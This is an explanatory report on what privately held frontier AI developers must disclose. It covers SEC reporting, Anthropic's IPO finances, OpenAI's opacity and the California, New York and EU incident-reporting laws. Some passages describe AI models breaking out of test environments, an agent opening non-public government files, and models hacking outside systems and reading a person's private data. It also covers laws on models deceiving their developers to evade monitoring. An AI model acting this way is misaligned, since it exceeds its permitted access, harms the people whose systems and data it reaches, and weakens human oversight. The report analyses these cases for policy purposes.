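# Disclosure and audit requirements for privately held frontier AI developers

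## Why can a frontier AI developer publish so little, and which ones still can?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Several have grown as large as the biggest industrial groups on money from private investors, and in the United States a company financed this way has to disclose very little to the public. It need not publish its annual accounts, the lawsuits against it or who can dismiss its chief executive. American securities law bases those duties mainly on how a company sells its shares and how many people hold them. The duties do not depend on how many people rely on the company's products or how hazardous its technology is.

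### Private and reporting companies

A private developer is a company that builds frontier models and has no duty to file periodic public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale and trading of shares. Most companies that have this duty, called reporting companies, acquire it by selling shares to the public, which requires a prospectus on Form S-1. Some acquire it because they exceed a set number of shareholders of record. The Substack writer dornamoini points out in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that registering with the SEC and listing on an exchange are separate steps, so a company can report without listing its shares.

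A reporting company files an annual report (Form 10-K) with audited accounts and a description of its business, main risks, significant lawsuits and directors. It also files shorter interim reports (Form 10-Q), traditionally every quarter, though President Trump was moving to end quarterly reporting in 2025 (Strauss and O'Reilly, *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*). Certain events, such as a change of auditor or a serious cyberattack, require a separate report (Form 8-K), generally within four business days. Much of what goes into these documents depends on materiality, the test of whether a reasonable investor would probably consider a fact important. As of early 2026, SEC rules did not specifically address modern AI risks (Jia, *The LLM Public Offering*), so disclosure of most facts about a model depends on this general test.

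Frontier developers stayed outside this system by funding their growth almost entirely with venture capital and private placements, which are sales of shares to selected investors. A private placement usually doesn't require the developer to publish anything beyond a short notice of the sale.

Private developers are still subject to some laws. Federal anti-fraud rules cover private share sales too, so a founder who gives investors made-up revenue figures risks a lawsuit from them and an action by the SEC. These rules prohibit false and misleading statements but seldom require a company to disclose anything. AI-specific statutes, such as California's 2025 law on frontier models, apply to developers regardless of who owns them, but they cover safety rather than financial accounts.

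Contracts often require more disclosure. Large investors usually bargain for regular accounts and sometimes for a board seat. But only the parties can enforce these terms, and investors normally promise to keep what they learn confidential. OpenAI has told its investors that it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The public knows this from Financial Times reporting, which Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) relayed.

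A private company can also voluntarily adopt the habits of a reporting company. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April 2026 that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", including in how it measured revenue, according to Fortune (2026). She added that once a company is public, other people check its balance sheet and the SEC oversees it. Until then, readers without access to OpenAI's accounts cannot test her claim.

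### How one failed test reaches different readers

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it breaks out of the closed test environment in four out of a hundred runs. The developer adds a safeguard, repeats the test and then releases the model.

Public disclosure is information that anyone can read, including customers, researchers, journalists and competitors. Here it might be two sentences in a document that accompanies the release. The developer would rightly leave out the method of escape, since a full description would help anyone who wanted to reproduce it.

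In confidential reporting, a company gives information to a regulator that does not publish it. The regulator could receive the method, the date, the number of runs and the details of the safeguard, and could compare the case with other developers' reports. The public would not learn about the escape or what the regulator did about it.

Audit access lets an outside examiner inspect non-public information and systems and question staff to reach a conclusion. The examiner could read the logs of all hundred runs, ask the engineers whether they discarded earlier test results, and rerun the test on the finished model. This is the only channel in which the outsider does not depend on the company's account, though the conclusion may still go to only a handful of people.

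The people who use this non-public material have different jobs. An outside director, a board member who is neither an employee nor a manager of the company, helps decide whether to approve the release, delay it or replace the chief executive. Logs of a hundred runs would be little help in a board meeting. The director needs to hear about the failure before the release date, and to hear the safety staff's view where it differs from management's.

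An auditor has no say over the release and has to reach a conclusion about a claim, such as that the developer followed its safety framework. This framework is the developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The auditor needs the raw records because management's summary is part of what the auditor is checking. A regulator monitors several companies and enforces the law against them, so it needs dated facts in the same form from each, and the power to ask for more when something looks wrong. The material an auditor needs could overwhelm an agency with few model specialists.

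The word "audit" covers two kinds of work. In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm samples contracts, invoices and bank records, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly under established accounting rules. In a safety audit, an examiner checks a developer's claims about the risks of its models and the safeguards around them, but has no equally settled rules to check them against. An accounting firm would consider the model's escape only if it affected the company's finances, for example if a customer had sued and the company needed to set funds aside. A clean financial opinion is therefore no evidence that a model is safe, and a developer with excellent safeguards may still be running out of cash. Private companies also commission financial audits, often for lenders or investors, but once a company becomes a reporting company, the public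 has the right to read the results.

### Who is private in December 2026

| Developer | Status | Accounts on public file with the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Its own |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Those of the SpaceX group |
| Google's AI units | Part of Alphabet, a listed group | Those of the Alphabet group |
| Meta's AI unit | Part of Meta, a listed group | Those of the Meta group |
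| OpenAI | Private; listing put off to 2027 | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Private | None |
| Mistral (France) | Private | None |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private; plans to list in early 2027 | None |

Anthropic went from private developer to listed company in under six months. It first filed on 1 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). That filing was confidential, so SEC staff could read and question the draft but the public could not see it. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began 24 days later. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, or $107.3 billion including a private placement to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, The Tech Portal reported. It was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion base offering in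 June. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors. Anthropic's first annual report, for 2026, is due in early 2027.

OpenAI has taken only the first of these steps. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated 8 June, it said it was announcing the draft because it expected a leak. It gave no date for a listing and wrote that some of its plans, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company". In November its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). By 1 December the target was the first half of 2027, and Exame described a private round in some difficulty. OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at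 a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after aiming in September for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, and the round had not closed.

The same article compares operating losses for the latest quarter of about $13.5 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. Anthropic published its figure in an amended prospectus on 2 November, and investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates a material fact. OpenAI's figure comes from press reporting. No OpenAI director has publicly vouched for it, and readers cannot check which costs it includes.

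Even basic facts about the smaller American laboratories are uncertain. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and called its product mysterious. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cited The Economist for a total of $8 billion and a valuation of $32 billion. A later investment may explain the difference, but the company publishes no accounts that would show whether it does.

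Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, was in talks in September to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. On 9 November, the Russian-language report *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) cited Business Insider as reporting that a $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation was nearly complete. The company and the lead investor, Accel, declined to comment.

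Mistral and DeepSeek also remain private, and the SEC would not normally supervise either company. Mistral announced its latest round, €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. DeepSeek completed a private round of $15 billion in October, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek plans to list in early 2027 (NDTV Profit, *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding*). A listing in Shanghai would bring DeepSeek under Chinese disclosure rules. Its rival Zhipu has already listed in Hong Kong, as City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round* notes, while Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was still raising private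 money.

A listing does not guarantee much information about an AI unit inside a larger group. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX report results for the whole group and for segments based on how management runs the business. AI results can therefore be included in an advertising segment or in central costs. A company can report separate figures for a unit that management treats as its own business, as Amazon does with its cloud division. Materiality also depends on the size of the whole group, so a lawsuit that would threaten a company of Mistral's size may be too small to matter to an Alphabet shareholder. Strauss and O'Reilly went further in an opinion article written before SpaceX and Anthropic listed, saying that listed companies disclose "only platitudes" about AI, but they gave no count of filings to support this.

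### Why not treat them like Cargill or Koch?

The United States has long had very large private companies. Cargill, which trades grain and processes meat, and Koch Industries, which refines oil, do not publish full accounts. Before arguing for disclosure, dornamoini presents the opposing case, citing these two companies and SpaceX, which was then still private. The objection is that such companies stay private, the country is fine, and forcing a firm to open its books merely because it grew would set a bad precedent.

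The essay answers that businesses have built frontier models into their daily operations faster and more deeply than they ever did with the products of a private company of similar size. According to the essay, OpenAI has 910 million weekly users and more than nine million paying business users, and an outage of about twelve hours in June 2025 broke customer-service tools running on its models. The outage is good evidence that businesses depend on OpenAI, but it gives little reason to make the company publish its accounts, which would neither have prevented nor predicted the outage. The essay also cites a November 2025 failure at the network company Cloudflare, which already files full reports with the SEC. Customers also depend on other private companies, such as Cargill.

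Customers' dependence on a developer is a stronger argument for disclosure when the developer's solvency is in doubt. A business that has built its service on one developer's model has reason to ask whether that developer can pay for its computing next year. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 and was still consuming billions of dollars a month, according to Exame, so its survival in its present form depends on investors continuing to fund it. Cargill and Koch, by contrast, have long financed themselves largely from profits and borrowing. Strauss and O'Reilly argue from the investors' side that a company that draws on the public's savings at scale should meet the public's standards of disclosure. This principle is not specific to AI, and they apply it equally to the payments company Stripe and the software company Databricks.

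Cargill and Koch keep their finances private, but government officials examine the operations that could hurt the public. Federal inspectors work inside Cargill's meat plants, and environmental agencies issue permits for Koch's refineries and inspect them. Jia observes that frontier developers have no single regulator comparable to the Food and Drug Administration for medicines. The comparison with Cargill and Koch is therefore a fair objection to a rule that would make companies publish accounts because of their size alone, but a weak objection to a duty to report safety risks.

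Advocates of disclosure disagree about whether securities law should carry that second duty. dornamoini argues that it is the wrong tool for AI safety, which needs its own rules. Strauss and O'Reilly would add AI incidents to the events that a reporting company must announce, because they think the risks worth disclosing arise from commercial competition and show up in a firm's operations, customers and earnings. Their approach would cover a major outage or the loss of an essential supplier. It would be less useful for the escaped model in the example above. A developer that fixed the fault before release, at little cost, might have nothing material to tell its shareholders, but a safety regulator would want to know how the model got out.

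## What financial information is missing while a developer is private?

Private developers tend to publish the figures that suit them, such as the size of a funding round, the valuation and some measure of sales growth. They rarely publish their recorded revenue, losses, cash or existing commitments to pay for computing power, which a customer, lender or official would need to judge whether the company can cover its costs. Outsiders also struggle to learn how far the company depends on a few customers or suppliers, whether those suppliers are also investors in it, and how much it spends on safety.

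Outsiders can gauge what was missing in Anthropic's case by comparing the information that circulated while it was private with what it later filed. Its prospectus of 26 October 2026 contained accounts up to 30 June. An amendment on 2 November extended them to 30 September, and another amendment followed on 10 November.

### Run-rates and recorded revenue

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure, which a casual reader could mistake for a year's actual sales. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion in early April 2026 and over $47 billion in late May, according to figures that the investment firm InterCapital collected. Anthropic's filed revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, including $11.56 billion in the second quarter.

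Anthropic's run-rate is higher than its first-half accounts would suggest because its sales grew quickly. The company calculates run-rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The result is what Anthropic would earn in a year if sales stayed at their latest level. A run-rate of $47 billion means about $3.9 billion a month, but Anthropic earned far less than that in January, and the first-half accounts include January's actual revenue.

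Anthropic's announced run-rates roughly match its recorded revenue. If the run-rate rose in a straight line from $9 billion to $30 billion over the first quarter, it averaged $19.5 billion, which would bring in about $4.9 billion over three months. Anthropic recorded $4.73 billion for the quarter, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a page on the research site Sacra. Second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46 billion, close to the May announcement. Anthropic therefore calculated its run-rates accurately by its own formula. But nobody outside the company could check this before the revenue figures came out, and accounting rules don't define run-rate revenue, so another developer could calculate it by multiplying its best week's revenue by 52.

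Developers may also count sales differently. When a customer buys access to Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon keeps part of the price. A company that reports gross revenue counts the full price as revenue and Amazon's share as an expense, while a company that reports net revenue counts only what it keeps. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that the gross method inflates Anthropic's headline figures compared with those of competitors that report net. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters story based on a leaked draft of the prospectus, later reported that sales through cloud marketplaces came to $2.16 billion in 2025, of which the platforms kept roughly $351 million. Subtracting the platforms' share would lower Anthropic's revenue for the year by only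 about 8%.

### A net loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's 2026 results, in billions of dollars, look alarming in the last column and fairly ordinary in the one before it. The figures come from Sacra and a Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The first-quarter results are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter results.

| Period | Recorded revenue | Operating result | Net result |
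|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.73 | −1.67 | −14.4 |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | +0.97 | −66.3 |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | −0.57 | −23.3 |
| Nine months | 33.24 | −1.26 | −104.0 |

Anthropic's operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million for the first half, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Another $72.4 billion of the net loss came from a revaluation, mostly of convertible notes, a form of debt that later turns into shares. The net loss was so large because investors had come to value Anthropic much more highly. If an investor lends a company $1 billion through such a note and the company's valuation then triples, the shares it owes the investor are worth about $3 billion. Accounting rules treat the extra $2 billion as a loss, although no cash has left the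 company.

That leaves about $7.7 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reported $8.76 billion of "other expenses" that the prospectus's summary pages did not explain. New York Times reporters Muppidi and Hirsch noted in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic also earned more than $1 billion in interest. Subtracting that interest from the other expenses accounts for the remainder.

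Cash gives a better idea of whether the company can survive. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using a net $2 billion a year earlier. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Before the filing, the investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) had described $126.8 billion of Anthropic's capital as "deployed", when most of it was probably in the bank.

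Private briefings can also be flattering without being false. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* (Business Standard). The November amendment showed an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. The adjusted figure excludes shares given to employees as pay and about $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

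### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Purchase commitments were the largest gap. By September, Anthropic had announced just over $180 billion of computing commitments, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Later that month, Reuters reported from the leaked draft that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic said in the draft that about 80% of this spending either could not be cancelled or was owed whether or not it used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, excluding a further $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts.

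Some of the increase came from new contracts. For example, the maximum cost of Anthropic's computing deals with xAI rose from $84.5 billion in the draft to $120.5 billion in the October filing, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes. But National Law Review found that Anthropic left its table of obligations blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the October prospectus. The public got the total 17 days before trading began. By 10 November, the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

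Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, The Tech Portal reports. The commitments in the first November amendment were almost seven times as large, but the payments run until 2045. Only $69.8 billion fell due in the following 12 months, so Anthropic could have paid that from its existing money without the proceeds of the listing.

The years after that look harder. Anthropic expected to incur $447.5 billion of the total by the end of 2030. After the first year's payments, about $378 billion remains for the next three and a quarter years, or roughly $116 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic will have to increase its sales considerably, raise more money or get out of some contracts. It can end one of those contracts, with xAI's parent SpaceX, from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch.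 These calculations require the payment due dates, which a private developer has no duty to publish.

In July, Cape Fear Advisors tried to reconstruct these obligations in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by searching the SEC filings of Anthropic's suppliers and investors. The data-center company TeraWulf had disclosed a twenty-year lease in Kentucky. A financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic had about $35 billion of debt, but the details were spread across four other companies' filings. A contract with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings. This method finds only contracts that a listed partner considers worth reporting, and it cannot produce a total.

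### Customers, and suppliers that are also investors

Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic was less dependent on its largest customers in the first nine months of 2026, when the top five provided about a quarter of revenue and none exceeded 10%. It did not name the customers. A company that relies on a few customers without long-term contracts can lose revenue quickly while its computing payments stay the same.

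Some of Anthropic's suppliers have unusually large influence. Amazon and Google supply it with computing power, sell its models to their cloud customers, compete with it and own part of it. At the offering price, each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity expected to cost more than $20 billion, CNA reports.

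In deals like AMD's, the supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. The supplier then reports higher revenue, the developer reports a successful funding round, and other investors may read both as signs of independent demand. This is not improper in itself, since the supplier gets shares and the developer gets chips it needs. But a reader would want to know whether the developer would have bought the same chips at the same price from a company that had not invested, and whether the investment depends on the purchase. Amazon's arrangement has such a link between funding and supply. According to Cape Fear Advisors, which found it in Amazon's quarterly report, a credit facility for Anthropic opens as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing power.

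A developer that relies on the same companies for funding and computing power could lose both at once. PitchBook adds that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic's revenue would fall too, because so many of its sales go through them.

A listing does not guarantee full disclosure of these deals. The SEC's rule on transactions with large shareholders covers owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Anthropic has a nonvoting Class N, held mainly by strategic business partners, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Disclosure of a partner's contract may therefore depend on whether the contract is material to the company.

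### Spending on safety

Anthropic did not say in its draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It did say that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. In a September blog post, it said that during a sample week in July, safety received 6% of the computing power devoted to AI research and development, and 12% of that used for research driven by AI.

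These percentages are more than most developers disclose, but they cover one week that the company chose, and they depend on what it counts as safety work. That might include testing for dangerous capabilities, or training a model to refuse harmful requests, which also makes the product easier to sell. Accounting rules have no separate category for safety spending, so becoming a reporting company does little to fill this gap. A larger safety budget also would not prove that the safeguards work. The figure would be most useful if reported over time under a fixed definition, because an outside director could then ask about a sharp cut.

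### What outsiders know about OpenAI

The public learns about OpenAI's finances from the company's own statements and from unnamed people. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, The Information put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion. In August, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted a Financial Times report, citing "people with knowledge of the matter", that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen above $40 billion. OpenAI's reported forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026 could be consistent with both figures, because sales were growing. But OpenAI has not published a formula for annualized revenue as Anthropic has, so readers can't tell whether the $40 billion was calculated the same way.

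Such leaks can be accurate. In June, Fortune (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, about 6% below the filed figure. The $16.8 billion that investors heard for the third quarter was within 1% of the filed figure. The leaked numbers about OpenAI may be just as close, but most concern sales and losses, and they leave out the schedule of payments that mattered so much in Anthropic's case. OpenAI expects to share the costs of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, but no public accounts show how much OpenAI must pay, or when.

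### Who audits a private company's accounts?

No general federal law requires a private American company to have its accounts audited solely because of its size. If a lender or investor insists on an audit, the company's board or management hires the accounting firm and decides who else may read the report, often on the condition that they keep it confidential.

The auditor of a private company normally follows the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own body. The auditor must be independent of the client and collect enough evidence to be reasonably confident that the accounts contain no material errors. States license the accountants, and other accounting firms periodically review their work. A revenue figure audited this way would deserve much more trust than a run-rate in a press release.

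A reporting company's auditor must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB sets the standards for these audits and inspects the audit firms, every year if they audit more than 100 reporting companies and at least every three years otherwise. SEC rules prohibit the auditor from keeping its client's books and require a new lead partner after five years. In a listed company, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, rather than management. Some researchers regard the PCAOB's inspections as a model for AI audits.

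A reporting company's management must also assess its internal controls every year. These are the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. At an AI developer, one control might require an employee to compare a cloud provider's usage records with the amount billed before anyone records the revenue. At large reporting companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on the controls. A private company's auditor looks at them when planning the audit but usually gives no opinion on them.

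The SEC's long-standing transition rule for newly listed companies lets Anthropic leave the internal control assessment out of its first annual report, but the second, due in early 2028, must include it. The interim accounts in a prospectus are also normally unaudited. Until its first annual report arrives, Anthropic's 2026 figures are therefore likely to be less thoroughly checked than its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion.

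OpenAI probably already has audited annual accounts, since the SEC expects a confidential draft prospectus like OpenAI's to include them. Proposals to make large private companies publish such accounts would mostly change who can read them.

### Does financial strain affect safety decisions?

A developer with large fixed payments has a reason to release models quickly, because a delay for further testing costs more when a large computing bill is due soon. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic wrote in its draft that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to compete.

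Enforcing usage policies and commercial terms also costs a developer revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than the company's operating loss for the period. Some of these violations may have been purely commercial, such as unauthorized resale, but a company short of cash would find it harder to give up that revenue.

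Developers have accepted such costs in some recent cases. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI held back a new model in September after it performed poorly in safety tests, the Los Angeles Times reported, although OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic. But both companies could still raise billions from investors, so neither case shows what a developer would do if it were about to run out of cash.

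Studies of older industries have linked financial strain to worse safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable American airlines had higher accident rates, particularly the smaller ones. Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that workplace injuries increased with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell. These studies were possible because airlines and employers had to report accidents and injuries in a common form. Frontier developers have no comparable public record of safety failures, and the private ones do not publish their finances, so nobody can yet measure whether the same link exists at these companies, though it is plausible.

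## What must developers report about safety risks and incidents?

Three laws require the largest frontier developers to report on safety, regardless of who owns them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All three require developers to publish summaries, report to an authority and report serious incidents by a deadline.

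### Who must report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish its safety framework and review it at least once a year. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A smaller developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

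This law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

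The revenue test lets some well-funded developers avoid most of these duties. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars, but it probably has little revenue, and if so, it counts as a smaller developer. Private developers don't publish their revenue, so outsiders can't check which ones count as large. New York originally defined large developers by their computing. An amendment replaced that definition with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

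The EU has no revenue test. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so they can cover Mistral and DeepSeek. The Act covers safety reporting only briefly. The details are in the safety and security chapter of a July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

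| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York; extra duties above a revenue threshold | Developers offering models with systemic risk in the EU, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
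| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; transparency reports | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Sent to an authority | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports, to the EU's AI Office |
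| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

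New York's 72-hour deadline is the shortest for most incidents. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's announcement of the law, so a long internal investigation could delay the deadline. The new office may accept reports that a developer makes under an approved federal standard, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped a requirement for outside audits.

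California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out most details to keep readers from guessing which company an incident concerns. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, developers may also redact the documents they publish, but they must generally describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

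### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, before or without a public release. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use. A developer could therefore use a powerful model in its own research for a year without publishing a report on it.

A large developer must, however, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Its published framework must explain how it reviews such risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it would deal with a model that gets around human oversight. But the law does not prescribe a method for these assessments, and the office receives only a summary, so the quality of the information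 depends largely on the developer.

In New York, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The EU's duties depend mainly on whether a developer offers a model in the EU, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company. If a signatory of the code does offer a model there, it must also tell the AI Office how it uses that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

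Anthropic uses its models to help build new ones, and its prospectus warns that a model could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Flaws could therefore spread to new models before any release triggers a public report.

### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks largely by itself, opened non-public Australian government files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, Reuters, 2026) mentions a report that an OpenAI model breached the country's health-system database.

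Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, in intrusions dating back to April. *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that an error had left four models connected to the internet and that they entered other organizations' systems in sessions of up to 34 hours. One model found a password, made itself an administrator and read a person's private data.

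California probably did not require either company to report. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident depends on actual harm. It covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Both cases involved the kind of unsupervised hacking that the law lists as a source of catastrophic risk, but nothing suggests that either came near the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

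Only one part of the definition applies without injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's models got onto the internet because of the company's error, which is hard to describe as deception by the models. OpenAI would have had to report its agent if the agent had hidden its actions from the company in this way, but opening the files would not be enough.

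If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. Its notice to Australia would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. The period between April and 30 July would not by itself make Anthropic late, because the deadline depends on when the company found the intrusions. A developer that seldom checks its logs therefore gets more time to report than one that checks them daily.

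New York's law was not yet in force. Even after it takes effect in January, its 72-hour reporting deadline may not apply to similar cases, because the amended act uses California's term "critical safety incident" and appears to follow California's definition.

The EU code fits these cases better because it explicitly includes cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days. Even if OpenAI learned of the Australian incident on the last day of August, the deadline would have been 5 September, five days before it told Australia. The duty would apply only if the AI Office regarded an incident in Australia as within its remit and the developers offered the models in the EU. Either company may have filed a report, but these reports are confidential, so the public would not know.

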